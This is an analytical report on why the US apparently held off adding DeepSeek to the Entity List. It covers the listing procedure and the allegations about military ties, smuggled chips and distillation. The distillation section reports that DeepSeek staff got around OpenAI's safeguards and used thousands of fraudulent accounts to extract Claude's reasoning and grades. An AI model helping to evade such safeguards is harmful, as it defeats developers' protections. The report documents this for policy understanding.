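# The reported US decision to hold off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List

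## What Reuters reported and how the Entity List works

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that became well known in January 2025, when its low-cost model unsettled the American technology industry. It releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Entity List is a US government list of foreign companies, institutions and people to whom nobody may send US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, publishes the list and refuses most applications to supply the companies on it.

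On 16 June 2026 Reuters reported, in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, that a committee of several US departments had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025 but that the Commerce Department had not published the listing. The memory-chip maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and more than 100 other companies were in the same position. Reuters linked the delay to the Trump administration's wish to avoid escalating tensions with China. BIS began adding companies again in November 2026, but DeepSeek was still not on the list in early December.

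The credibility of the reported motive depends on who gave it to Reuters and on what the law lets Commerce do once the committee has approved an entity for listing.

### Who told Reuters what

Nearly everything new in Karen Freifeld's story came from people she did not name, and the support varies by claim.

| Claim in the June 2026 story | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The US has held off listing DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies | Two people familiar with the matter |
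| The committee has approved companies for the list and Commerce has not published them | The same two people |
| Officials also had their eye on Chinese sellers of restricted Nvidia chips and on makers of military drones and robot dogs | A third person |
| Jeffrey Kessler, under secretary of commerce for industry and security, has sought since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties, for fear of escalating tensions | One of the two people above, and an unstated number of others |
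| DeepSeek has supported China's military and intelligence operations | A senior State Department official, speaking to Reuters in 2025 |
| The gap in new listings since October 2025 was the longest in more than a decade | Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute |

The claim that the committee approved adding DeepSeek therefore rests on two anonymous people. Reuters cites no committee record, and nobody it names confirms the vote. Luck and a former Commerce official, Kevin Kurland, both criticise the lack of new listings, which anyone can see in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules. Their remarks are good evidence of a pause, but they aren't evidence about DeepSeek. Still, two people agreeing that a particular committee took this action is fairly solid sourcing for a story of this kind, and BIS did not deny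 it when Reuters asked.

The third person described an earlier stage, in which officials had identified the chip sellers as security risks and the drone makers as potential targets. Reuters does not report that the committee had voted on these companies, which may or may not overlap with the 100-odd approved ones.

The evidence for the motive is weaker than the evidence for the delay. It is unclear whether the administration's wish to avoid tension was reported by sources or inferred by Reuters, because the story's opening sentence mentions it just after the words "according to two people familiar with the matter". The sourcing for the sentence about Kessler is clearer. He runs BIS, so he is well placed to hold back a listing, and several people told Reuters that he was doing so with Chinese companies. But they were describing his general practice, and nobody in the story explains why DeepSeek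 in particular stayed off the list. The story includes no comment from Kessler. The timing fits the trade truce that the US and China reached at Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, although Reuters does not mention the truce.

The same Reuters story gives a second explanation. Many people, it reports, see a larger problem in BIS's struggle to act or issue new rules at all under the second Trump administration. The story's example has little to do with avoiding offense to Beijing. Early in 2025, BIS said it would replace a Biden-era regulation on worldwide access to American AI chips, but by June 2026 it had published no replacement and was not enforcing the old rule. If BIS is struggling to act, DeepSeek could remain unlisted without anyone having decided to protect it.

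Kessler may have been worried about China and BIS may also have been stuck, but the two explanations would lead to different behaviour. If the worry was China, BIS could have kept listing companies from other countries, whereas a stuck bureau would list nobody. BIS listed no companies from any country in the eight months before the story, which fits paralysis at least as well as diplomacy. However, the testimony about Kessler supports the diplomatic explanation, and it is the only direct testimony about motive in the story.

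### The official responses

BIS did not directly answer Reuters' question about why it had stopped publishing additions, and it did not comment on DeepSeek or CXMT. It said it uses many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis to ensure we are combating ...". This is compatible with the report, because BIS applies the existing entries to licence applications and enforcement cases every day, whether or not it adds new ones.

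Reuters could not reach DeepSeek or CXMT outside normal business hours, so their lack of comment is not evidence for or against the allegations.

The Chinese government responded within a day. When an AFP journalist asked about the report at the Foreign Ministry's regular press conference on 17 June, spokesperson Lin Jian said the ministry had "noted relevant reports" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2026*, 2026). He objected to American export controls in general, accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing the list to suppress Chinese companies. He did not welcome the delay, confirm any understanding with Washington about it, or discuss DeepSeek's conduct.

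Chinese state media responded more favorably. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, who said the hold, if the report was true, was "a positive signal" for US-China relations. Hu had only the Reuters report to go on, so his comment shows how one Chinese commentator reacted to the delay but cannot confirm why it happened.

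### Two errors in the retelling

As other outlets passed the story on, two of its details changed, and both changes affect what one can conclude from it.

Accounts differ on who held the listing back. Reuters refers to the Trump administration as a whole, names Kessler as the official avoiding Chinese listings, and says the unpublished names are at the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* says in its headline that the White House held off, and the article attributes this to Reuters. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, also says the White House held back. Kessler is a political appointee and may well have been following the president's wishes, or guessing at them, but Reuters reports no instruction from the White House. If the president ordered the hold, it presumably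 lasts as long as he wants it to, but if it comes from one under secretary's caution, a different under secretary could end it. Tom's Hardware also connects the hold to the run-up to Trump's state visit to China, which the Reuters story of 16 June does not mention.

The other error concerns the committee's reasons. Reuters reports the approval alongside the State Department official's allegation that DeepSeek helped China's military and intelligence services and tried to get American chips through shell companies, but it never says the committee acted on that allegation. Tom's Hardware and Collins both give the allegation as the reason for the planned listing. Tom's Hardware also says the committee acted after the official had spoken, whereas Reuters dates both to 2025 without saying which came first.

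The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* goes further and reports that the committee weighed complaints from the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. This is doubtful because, in Reuters' account, the committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, and the two companies made those complaints in 2026. The committee may still have had its own information about distillation before the companies complained.

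The military allegation quite likely played some part, since the State Department has a seat on the committee and one of the department's senior officials was making the accusation in the same year. This is still a guess, because BIS gives its reason for listing a company in the published rule, and it has not published one for DeepSeek.

### How a company gets onto the list

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain the rules for the list and determine what needs a US export licence, for which destinations and for which users. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* sets out the legal test in section 744.11 in full. To add a company, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security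 or foreign policy interests.

This standard is lower than what a court would require. The government has to be able to name facts, so a bare suspicion or a company's nationality should not be enough. But it need not show that the company broke any law, or even that it did anything. Risk is sufficient, and under section 744.11 that risk can come from circumstances outside the company's control, such as its home government repeatedly preventing American inspectors from checking where goods went. For example, the rule that ended the pause in November 2026 added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others to the list because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to users who are not allowed to have them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule contained no claim that any diversion had occurred.

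Section 744.11 gives five examples of conduct that can qualify:

- supporting terrorists
- strengthening the military of a government that the US has designated as a sponsor of terrorism
- making, servicing or transferring conventional weapons against US interests
- obstructing an inspection of how a buyer uses American goods
- behaving in a way that creates a risk of breaking the EAR, where reviewing exports in advance would help BIS to prevent it

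The alleged use of shell companies to obtain chips would fit best under the last of these. Support for Chinese intelligence fits none of them well, but the five are only examples, and the general test is broad enough to cover it. If the allegations against DeepSeek are true, the committee could easily have met the legal standard.

The committee is the End-User Review Committee, with members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out its procedure. Any department on the committee may propose a name to the chair, who comes from Commerce. The chair circulates the proposal, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless every member agrees to postpone.

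Adding a company takes a majority, so if the four regular departments vote, three must agree, and Commerce can be outvoted. The committee also decides which section of the EAR justifies the listing and, where that section leaves these points open, which goods need a licence and how BIS should treat applications. So if the two sources are right about the vote, officials have already chosen a legal basis for listing DeepSeek, and the public has not seen it. The procedure gives the company no chance to hear the case against it or reply before the vote.

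A department that disagrees with the result can appeal first to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a panel of assistant secretaries, then to the cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. A proposal also moves up a level if the members don't reach a majority by the deadline, for example because they split two against two.

These rules do not appear to have changed while DeepSeek's listing was pending. The supplement was last amended in September 2024, and CustomsMobile's copy, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, which the site last checked for updates on 6 August 2026, has the same wording.

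### Whether a vote obliges Commerce to publish

After a final vote, the chair passes the decision to BIS, which drafts an amendment to the list and publishes it in the Federal Register. This can happen quickly. The last additions before the pause, in BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), took effect on 8 October 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register the next day. BIS does not have to seek public comment first. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a later BIS rule on a related subject, cites the provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the bureau skip that step. So no legal formality explains a delay of many months.

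The central phrase in Supplement No. 5, that a final decision "shall operate as clearance by all member agencies to publish" the change, lets BIS publish but does not order it to. When a US department makes a rule, it usually circulates the draft to other departments and waits for their consent, which is called clearance. Here the committee's vote takes the place of that consent, so even a department that voted against a listing cannot block the rule by holding up the draft.

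Some of the wording suggests that BIS has a duty to carry out the committee's decisions. The supplement makes BIS responsible for drafting the changes those decisions "require", and under section 744.11 BIS "will implement" the section in accordance with them. On a fair reading, BIS may not overrule the committee, for instance by declaring the vote void or publishing a different set of names as if the committee had chosen them.

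Supplement No. 5 gives the committee 30 days to vote but sets no deadline for BIS to publish, which suggests the omission was deliberate. The regulations assume that publication will follow a vote, but there is no date after which Commerce violates them by not publishing. One could argue that a long enough delay amounts to a refusal, which would conflict with the duty to implement, but the text doesn't specify how long that would be.

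The procedure also offers no remedy to the departments that won the vote, because only a department dissatisfied with the outcome can appeal. If State or Defense voted to list DeepSeek and the motion passed, they got the outcome they wanted and have nothing to appeal. They can still complain to the president by ordinary political means.

This gives Commerce far more power than the voting rules do. The committee can outvote it, but because Commerce drafts and publishes the list, it can keep an approved name off for as long as it likes, without giving reasons and without anyone outside the government knowing. Commerce could have fought the listing openly by appealing up to the president, who would then have had to decide. Reuters' sources describe no such appeal. They say the committee approved names and Commerce did not publish them, which the regulations allow.

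Until BIS publishes a name, the committee's approval has no legal effect on anyone outside the government. Under section 744.11, the licence requirement applies when a company "that is listed on the Entity List" takes part in a transaction, to the extent that the list specifies. An American firm that sold DeepSeek ordinary office software in June 2026 would have broken no Entity List rule, even if it had read the Reuters story. Other parts of the EAR still applied, including the controls on sending advanced chips to China, which apply whether or not the buyer is listed.

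A careful supplier might avoid selling to a company as famous as DeepSeek even without a public listing. When BIS (2008) set up the present procedure, it said the list "provides notice to the public" about risky recipients. A supplier who has never heard of a small parts trader gets no such notice from a secret vote. One of Reuters' sources similarly argued that publishing the names of the lesser-known companies awaiting listing mattered even more, because American suppliers may not know what business those companies are in.

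BIS can restrict a company without naming it publicly by sending particular exporters an "is informed" letter, which tells them they need a licence to send specified items to that company. The committee may choose this instead of a listing. A letter requires the same reasonable cause as a listing, but it binds only the exporters who receive it. Reuters does not report any letters about DeepSeek, but outsiders cannot rule them out because exporters don't have to announce that they have received one.

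### What a listing does and how it ends

Once a company is on the list, anyone who wants to send it the items named in its entry needs a licence from BIS. The entry often covers everything subject to the EAR, so even a desk lamp may need a licence if it comes from the United States. The requirement also applies to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country, so a distributor in Malaysia needs a licence to pass an American-made server to a listed Chinese company. A few entries carry a footnote that applies the foreign direct product rule, which extends the requirement to some goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

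Licence exceptions, which let exporters ship many goods without applying for a licence, are almost entirely unavailable for listed companies, according to BIS's copy of section 744.16. Exporters have to apply case by case, which BIS says they can always do. For most entries, BIS works from a presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Some entries are less strict and, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025), require licences for only part of what the EAR covers. The terms that the committee chose for DeepSeek are not public, so one can only assume that they would resemble the usual ones.

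A listed company may ask BIS in writing to remove it or soften its entry. The committee handles the request on the same timetable as a new proposal, but the vote must be unanimous. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal through the same levels of review. The company cannot use the EAR's ordinary appeals process, and the committee's answer is the government's final decision. Section 744.11 lets BIS remove a company that has stopped the conduct that got it listed and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk.

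The difference between the two votes may help explain why an administration negotiating with Beijing would prefer to wait. If Commerce publishes a listing and later wants to withdraw it as part of a deal, State, Defense and Energy must all agree, or the dispute must be escalated, possibly to the president. If Commerce holds off, it needs nobody's agreement to leave things as they are, and it can still list the company the following week. This is an inference from the rules, and none of Reuters' sources offers it as Kessler's reasoning.

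### What a listing does not do

The Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company, but not what they get from it. Some of the coverage overstated its effect, implying that a listing would cut Americans off from DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware described the list as preventing American institutions from doing business with the companies on it, and suggested that DeepSeek's American users would feel the effect.

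Putting a company on the Entity List "does not create a prohibition on purchases" from it, according to BIS guidance. BIS does advise buyers to take care if the goods are of American origin, because the listed company may have obtained them without a licence. BIS's *Policy Guidance* says that a US company can have some dealings with a listed one, but warns that BIS regards every such transaction as a "red flag" that calls for caution.

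An American who opens DeepSeek's app, or downloads one of its open-weight models and runs it on a home computer, is receiving something from DeepSeek. A listing would not forbid either activity, remove the app from American app stores, or require websites that host the models to delete them. Bans on using DeepSeek on government devices rest on other legal powers.

Listing DeepSeek could complicate businesses' use of its chatbot, because technology and software count as items under the EAR and users send text to the company. If DeepSeek were on the list with the usual broad entry, an engineer who pasted her employer's unpublished chip designs into the app might be exporting technology to a listed company without a licence. Ordinary questions and published material would not raise the problem, and neither would running a downloaded model on the firm's own machines, since nothing goes back to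 DeepSeek.

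## The allegations against DeepSeek

American officials, lawmakers and companies mainly accuse DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services, seeking or obtaining American chips in breach of export controls, and training its models on the outputs of American models. Some of this is well documented, and some depends entirely on anonymous officials.

### The company and its models

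DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan panel that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, described DeepSeek's ownership in its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. On paper, a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en owned 99 percent of DeepSeek, but Liang controlled the company through his majority stake in the partnership. High-Flyer had put $420 million into DeepSeek at the start, and the two firms shared a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

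Since then DeepSeek has taken money from large outside investors. In November 2026 *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, an article on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, reported that DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) in its second funding round. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL led the round. The Pentagon has designated Tencent a Chinese military company, but its investment does not show that DeepSeek does military work. News of the round also came long after the End-User Review Committee reportedly approved the listing in 2025.

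DeepSeek became famous for R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, released on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). The company said that R1 and its earlier model V3 were on a par with the best from OpenAI and Meta, and that it had spent only $5.58 million on computing power. Many AI experts thought the true cost was much higher. Two of the allegations, that DeepSeek had better chips than it admitted and that it copied abilities other companies had paid to develop, would, if true, help to explain how it did so well for so little money.

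As of early December 2026, DeepSeek's newest model was V4.1-Flash-1017, an update to V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model released in September. DeepSeek announced the update in October, describing it as faster and less wordy than the previous version, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that V4.1-Flash beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests.

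### Support for the military and intelligence services

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" help to the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services and would probably continue to. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reproduces the story in full. The official said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to research institutions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The official also said that the company was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and other bodies connected to China's defence industry.

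Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and the official gave no example of a service DeepSeek had provided. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond. The official said the department had "nothing to announce at this time" when asked whether the US would impose export controls or sanctions on the company.

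The official also said that the support went "above and beyond" open access to DeepSeek's models. This distinction matters because anyone can download the models, so an army unit can install one on its own servers without paying DeepSeek, asking its permission or even telling it. The PLA's use of a model therefore does not by itself show that the company helped. But if DeepSeek's engineers adapt a model for an army laboratory, or keep it running there, the company has knowingly chosen to help.

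#### What the House committee found

The House committee's report, which came out two months before the interview, describes a set of connections but contains no example of DeepSeek working for the military. DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised technology zone in Hangzhou, it has ties to the state-backed research institute Zhejiang Lab, and Liang studied under an academic whose research includes drone swarms and battlefield systems. These would be reasons to look more closely at the company, but many Chinese technology firms could probably be tied to the state in similar ways.

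The committee has a better case on user data. DeepSeek's privacy policy says that it sends users' data to China, where the law obliges companies to share data with the authorities. The data includes chat histories, device details and typing patterns. Researchers at Feroot Security also found code in DeepSeek's web login page that links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the Pentagon has designated a Chinese military company. But the committee concedes that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". It established that Chinese agencies could get the data, whereas the State Department official said that DeepSeek was already handing it over.

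Nine days after the report, the committee's newsletter, House Select Committee on the CCP's *The Select* (2025), added two claims that were not in the report. It said that DeepSeek's tools had helped Chinese military research institutes to write code, among other things, and that DeepSeek had acquired Nvidia chips through shell companies. In October 2026, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, still called DeepSeek "a tool for the CCP" in House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), which welcomed an order banning it from the systems of federal civilian agencies. He cited the 2025 investigation and gave no new evidence.

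#### What the PLA has asked for

Researchers outside the government have found more, because the PLA advertises many of its purchases online. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, reviewed six months of these notices for the Jamestown Foundation, a defence research institute in Washington. They found dozens of documents that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. They acknowledge that this is a small number for a website that posts about 25,000 notices a day. However, the PLA presumably doesn't advertise its most sensitive work.

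According to the study, the contracts went to companies other than DeepSeek, and private firms won most of them. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, which supplies computers built on Huawei chips and is cleared for classified projects. A firm like this can install a published DeepSeek model on a server and sell the package to the army. Reuters saw the study before publication but could not verify all of the notices, according to Taipei Times (2025).

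In April 2026 two researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute at Georgetown University, published more specific examples from the thousands of PLA documents they had examined. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe these requests among others:

- In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province wanted a training system for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and be capable of "intelligent attack".
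- In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate documents, extract information from them, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- An undated notice sought a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.
- Another called for a DeepSeek model for use in propaganda and "psychological attack".

These documents leave little doubt that parts of the PLA want DeepSeek's models for military purposes, including offensive ones. However, the documents are requests, so they do not show that anyone delivered a working system. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot draw comprehensive conclusions about what the PLA has adopted. They add that the PLA can get civilian AI from non-traditional suppliers or by adopting open models "like DeepSeek's".

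One example shows why the 150 mentions of DeepSeek that the official cited are hard to interpret. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run a DeepSeek model and an Alibaba model in research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. A search of the records would count this as a mention of DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek may have had no part in the transaction. The official did not release the list, so nobody outside the government can say how many of the 150 mentions are like this.

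#### What Chinese military researchers write

Research papers add to the evidence that the PLA is interested in DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau cite authors at the National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, who recommend DeepSeek for electronic warfare because it could quickly combine radar, satellite and drone data. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop two of China's carrier-based fighters, has said his team already uses DeepSeek in its research.

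Some in the PLA have doubts about DeepSeek's models. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy wrote that R1 is too large for small autonomous weapons. They preferred V3 for these but found that it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other analysts worry that the open parts of the system could expose code or leak data. These sound like complaints from people testing whether a general-purpose product suits them. There would probably be fewer if DeepSeek were building models to the army's order, though it could be doing that elsewhere.

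Chinese military researchers also use models from companies that nobody accuses of working for the PLA. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA has very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. If use by the PLA were enough to make a developer a military supplier, Meta would be one too.

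#### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

Moolenaar returned to the subject on 28 January 2026 in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Citing documents that his committee had obtained from Nvidia, he described how the company's engineers had helped DeepSeek to train its models more efficiently. The documents concern 2024, and he conceded that "nothing in the public record" at the time marked DeepSeek as a military contractor. He wrote that DeepSeek's "true nature" became clear only later.

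For the military part of that later evidence, he cited the Jamestown study and reports that military hospitals and mobilisation planners were using DeepSeek. All of this concerns what the PLA did with the models. Moolenaar would probably not separate that from DeepSeek's own conduct, since he argues that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes it impossible to tell commercial entities from military ones. That is a reasonable argument for restricting exports to all Chinese AI companies, but it gives no particular reason to list DeepSeek.

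Nvidia replied that China has "more than enough domestic chips" for its military and that it would make no sense for the PLA to depend on American technology, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military*. This is hard to reconcile with the PLA laboratory's request for sixteen H100s. Nvidia had answered differently in October 2025, when Reuters asked it about earlier findings of this kind, saying that second-hand chips were no security concern and that military use of restricted products would be "a nonstarter" without support and maintenance, BusinessWorld reported. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded to Moolenaar's letter with its usual objection to overstretching national security. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment that Reuters sent outside Chinese business hours.

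### Access to American chips

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that it could still sell there, but the US later restricted some of those too. So when and how DeepSeek got a chip matters more than whether that chip is restricted now.

The House committee was unclear on this point. It wrote that DeepSeek reportedly uses "tens of thousands" of chips that are "currently restricted" from export to China. It took its numbers from the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips.

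| Nvidia chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Position under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Restricted since 2022. High-Flyer bought its stock in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Made for China. Restricted since 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Made for China. Not yet restricted when the House committee drafted its report |
| H100 | 10,000 | Restricted since 2022 |

DeepSeek or High-Flyer could have lawfully bought everything in this table except the H100s, which make up a sixth of the total.

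Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek had H100s. Three people told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had procured them after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI company had claimed on television. Reuters could not verify the number. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". The documents in Moolenaar's letter fit that account, because Nvidia staff wrote internally that training V3 had taken 2.788 million H800 hours. But the staff may have been repeating what DeepSeek told them, and the figure covers only V3.

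#### The shell companies

The State Department official who made the military claim also told Reuters that DeepSeek "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls. The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded and gave no details about the shell companies. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about them. Nvidia said it does not support parties that have violated US export controls or are on "entity lists".

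The official also said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. This access could have been legal. Reuters explained in the same story that Chinese companies could lawfully use restricted chips over the internet, in data centres in countries where the chips were allowed, unless the company was on a US blacklist or the exporter knew that it was helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek was not on a blacklist. In the same sentence, the official mentioned the shell companies and said that DeepSeek was "seeking" this kind of remote access in Southeast Asia. The remote access was probably legal, but buying chips through shell companies to send to China would not have been.

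A criminal case in Singapore is the closest thing to public evidence that chips were smuggled to DeepSeek, but it is weaker than the House committee suggested. The committee wrote that Singapore had charged three people "in connection with the illegal export" of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. According to Reuters, Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, and it was the local press that linked the case to the movement of chips to DeepSeek. The committee's own footnote cites a Reuters article whose headline describes the charge as fraud. The committee also noted that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether DeepSeek had imported restricted chips through Singapore.

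#### The Blackwell claim of 2026

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made a more definite accusation. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced, and that the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The model was presumably V4, which DeepSeek released in preview on 24 April.

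If this is true, the rules on remote access are no defence. The US has not allowed Blackwells into China, so somebody must have broken export controls to get them to Inner Mongolia. But the official would not tell Reuters how the government had learned of the chips or how DeepSeek had obtained them. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model before releasing it. That prediction makes the claim harder to check, because a model without such signs would be consistent with both the accusation and DeepSeek's innocence.

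The news site The Information had already reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on smuggled chips, and Reuters presented the official's statement as the US government's confirmation. The statement lends the earlier report some support, though both could be based on the same intelligence. Saif Khan and Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, treated the smuggling as established and used it to argue against selling China even Nvidia's weaker chips. Neither said he had separate knowledge of it.

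Nvidia declined to comment on the Blackwell claim, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy said Beijing opposes the "expansive use of export controls" and the politicising of trade and technology. It did not say whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia.

In February 2026, a senior official accused DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company, of using banned chips. It is odd that the administration let this accusation become public if it was trying to avoid friction with China over DeepSeek. According to Reuters' later account, the head of BIS had by then been avoiding listing Chinese companies for some months. Officials may have disagreed, and those who favoured a tougher line may have spoken to the press because they were losing the argument inside the government. Reuters reported that the news could further divide Washington policymakers over chip sales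 to China, but it does not give the official's reasons for speaking.

### Distillation of American models

American companies accuse DeepSeek of two forms of distillation. In one, a company trains its model to reproduce the answers of a stronger model. In the other, the stronger model grades the weaker model's answers, and the company trains its model on the grades.

OpenAI was the first to complain. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the company began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, and the House committee published part of a letter from OpenAI in its April 2025 report. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. It also pointed to phrases and patterns of reasoning in R1 that resembled those of OpenAI's models. The committee concluded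 that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy American models, in violation of the companies' terms of service.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, as quoted in The News. Reuters and Bloomberg said they had seen the memo, but FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it publicly. DeepSeek was preparing a major new model at the time.

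Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its model Claude to DeepSeek. The paper attributed more than 3.4 million others to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to MiniMax, both also Chinese AI laboratories. It put the total for the three companies at more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

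DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, according to Anthropic's figures. News reports often give only the totals, which make DeepSeek's part look far bigger than it was. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 24,000 accounts were DeepSeek's.

A small number of well-chosen exchanges can still be valuable. Anthropic says DeepSeek's requests concentrated on reasoning in many kinds of tasks, grading answers against a set of criteria, and producing politically safe replies to questions about subjects such as Chinese dissidents and party leaders. The grades would have let DeepSeek use Claude as a reward model, the part of a training system that scores a model's attempts so that the model learns to do better. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the political replies as examples to teach its own models to steer away from censored subjects. Anthropic argues that the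 rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it does not measure how much any DeepSeek model gained.

#### How good the evidence is

This evidence is better than what the public has for the other two accusations, because named companies are describing events on their own systems and Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Both companies also say DeepSeek used their models as graders, but this is only modest corroboration because OpenAI's letter had been public for ten months when Anthropic wrote its post. Neither company has released the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust.

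Both companies also gain if the US government acts against DeepSeek, a competitor that gives its models away. Anthropic used the post to argue for export controls on chips. Their accounts may still be true, but their interest in the outcome is a reason to want to see the records.

The claim has since spread beyond the two companies. The unnamed official who spoke to Reuters about Blackwell chips said that DeepSeek's new model had probably relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, singled out China for industrial-scale distillation in a memo, ASIS International reported. That month Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee in written testimony that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese ones of the practice. There is broad agreement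 in Washington that Chinese laboratories are doing this, but most of these statements are about China in general and add little to the case against DeepSeek.

#### Whether distillation is wrong

Even if all of this happened, people disagree about how serious it is. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" when a company applies it to its own models. It objects to a competitor distilling Anthropic's models through fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. These are breaches of a private company's rules. Anthropic does not say that DeepSeek broke export law, although it argues that distillation undermines the purpose of export controls by letting Chinese companies catch up in another way.

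DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on the February story, which repeated the distillation allegation along with the one about chips. The only reply from the Chinese side was the embassy's general objection.

### How the allegations measure up to the legal test

A significant risk to US security or foreign policy interests is enough to put a company on the Entity List, so several of the allegations would justify listing DeepSeek if they were true. But there is little public evidence for those allegations.

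| Allegation | Enough for a listing, if true? | What is public | Who vouches for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek provided services to PLA research institutions | Yes | Nothing that shows DeepSeek itself doing so | One unnamed State Department official |
| The PLA uses DeepSeek's published models | Doubtful on its own | Procurement notices and Chinese research papers | Nobody needs to |
| DeepSeek gives user data to Chinese surveillance agencies | Very likely | It stores the data in China, under laws that compel disclosure | The same State Department official |
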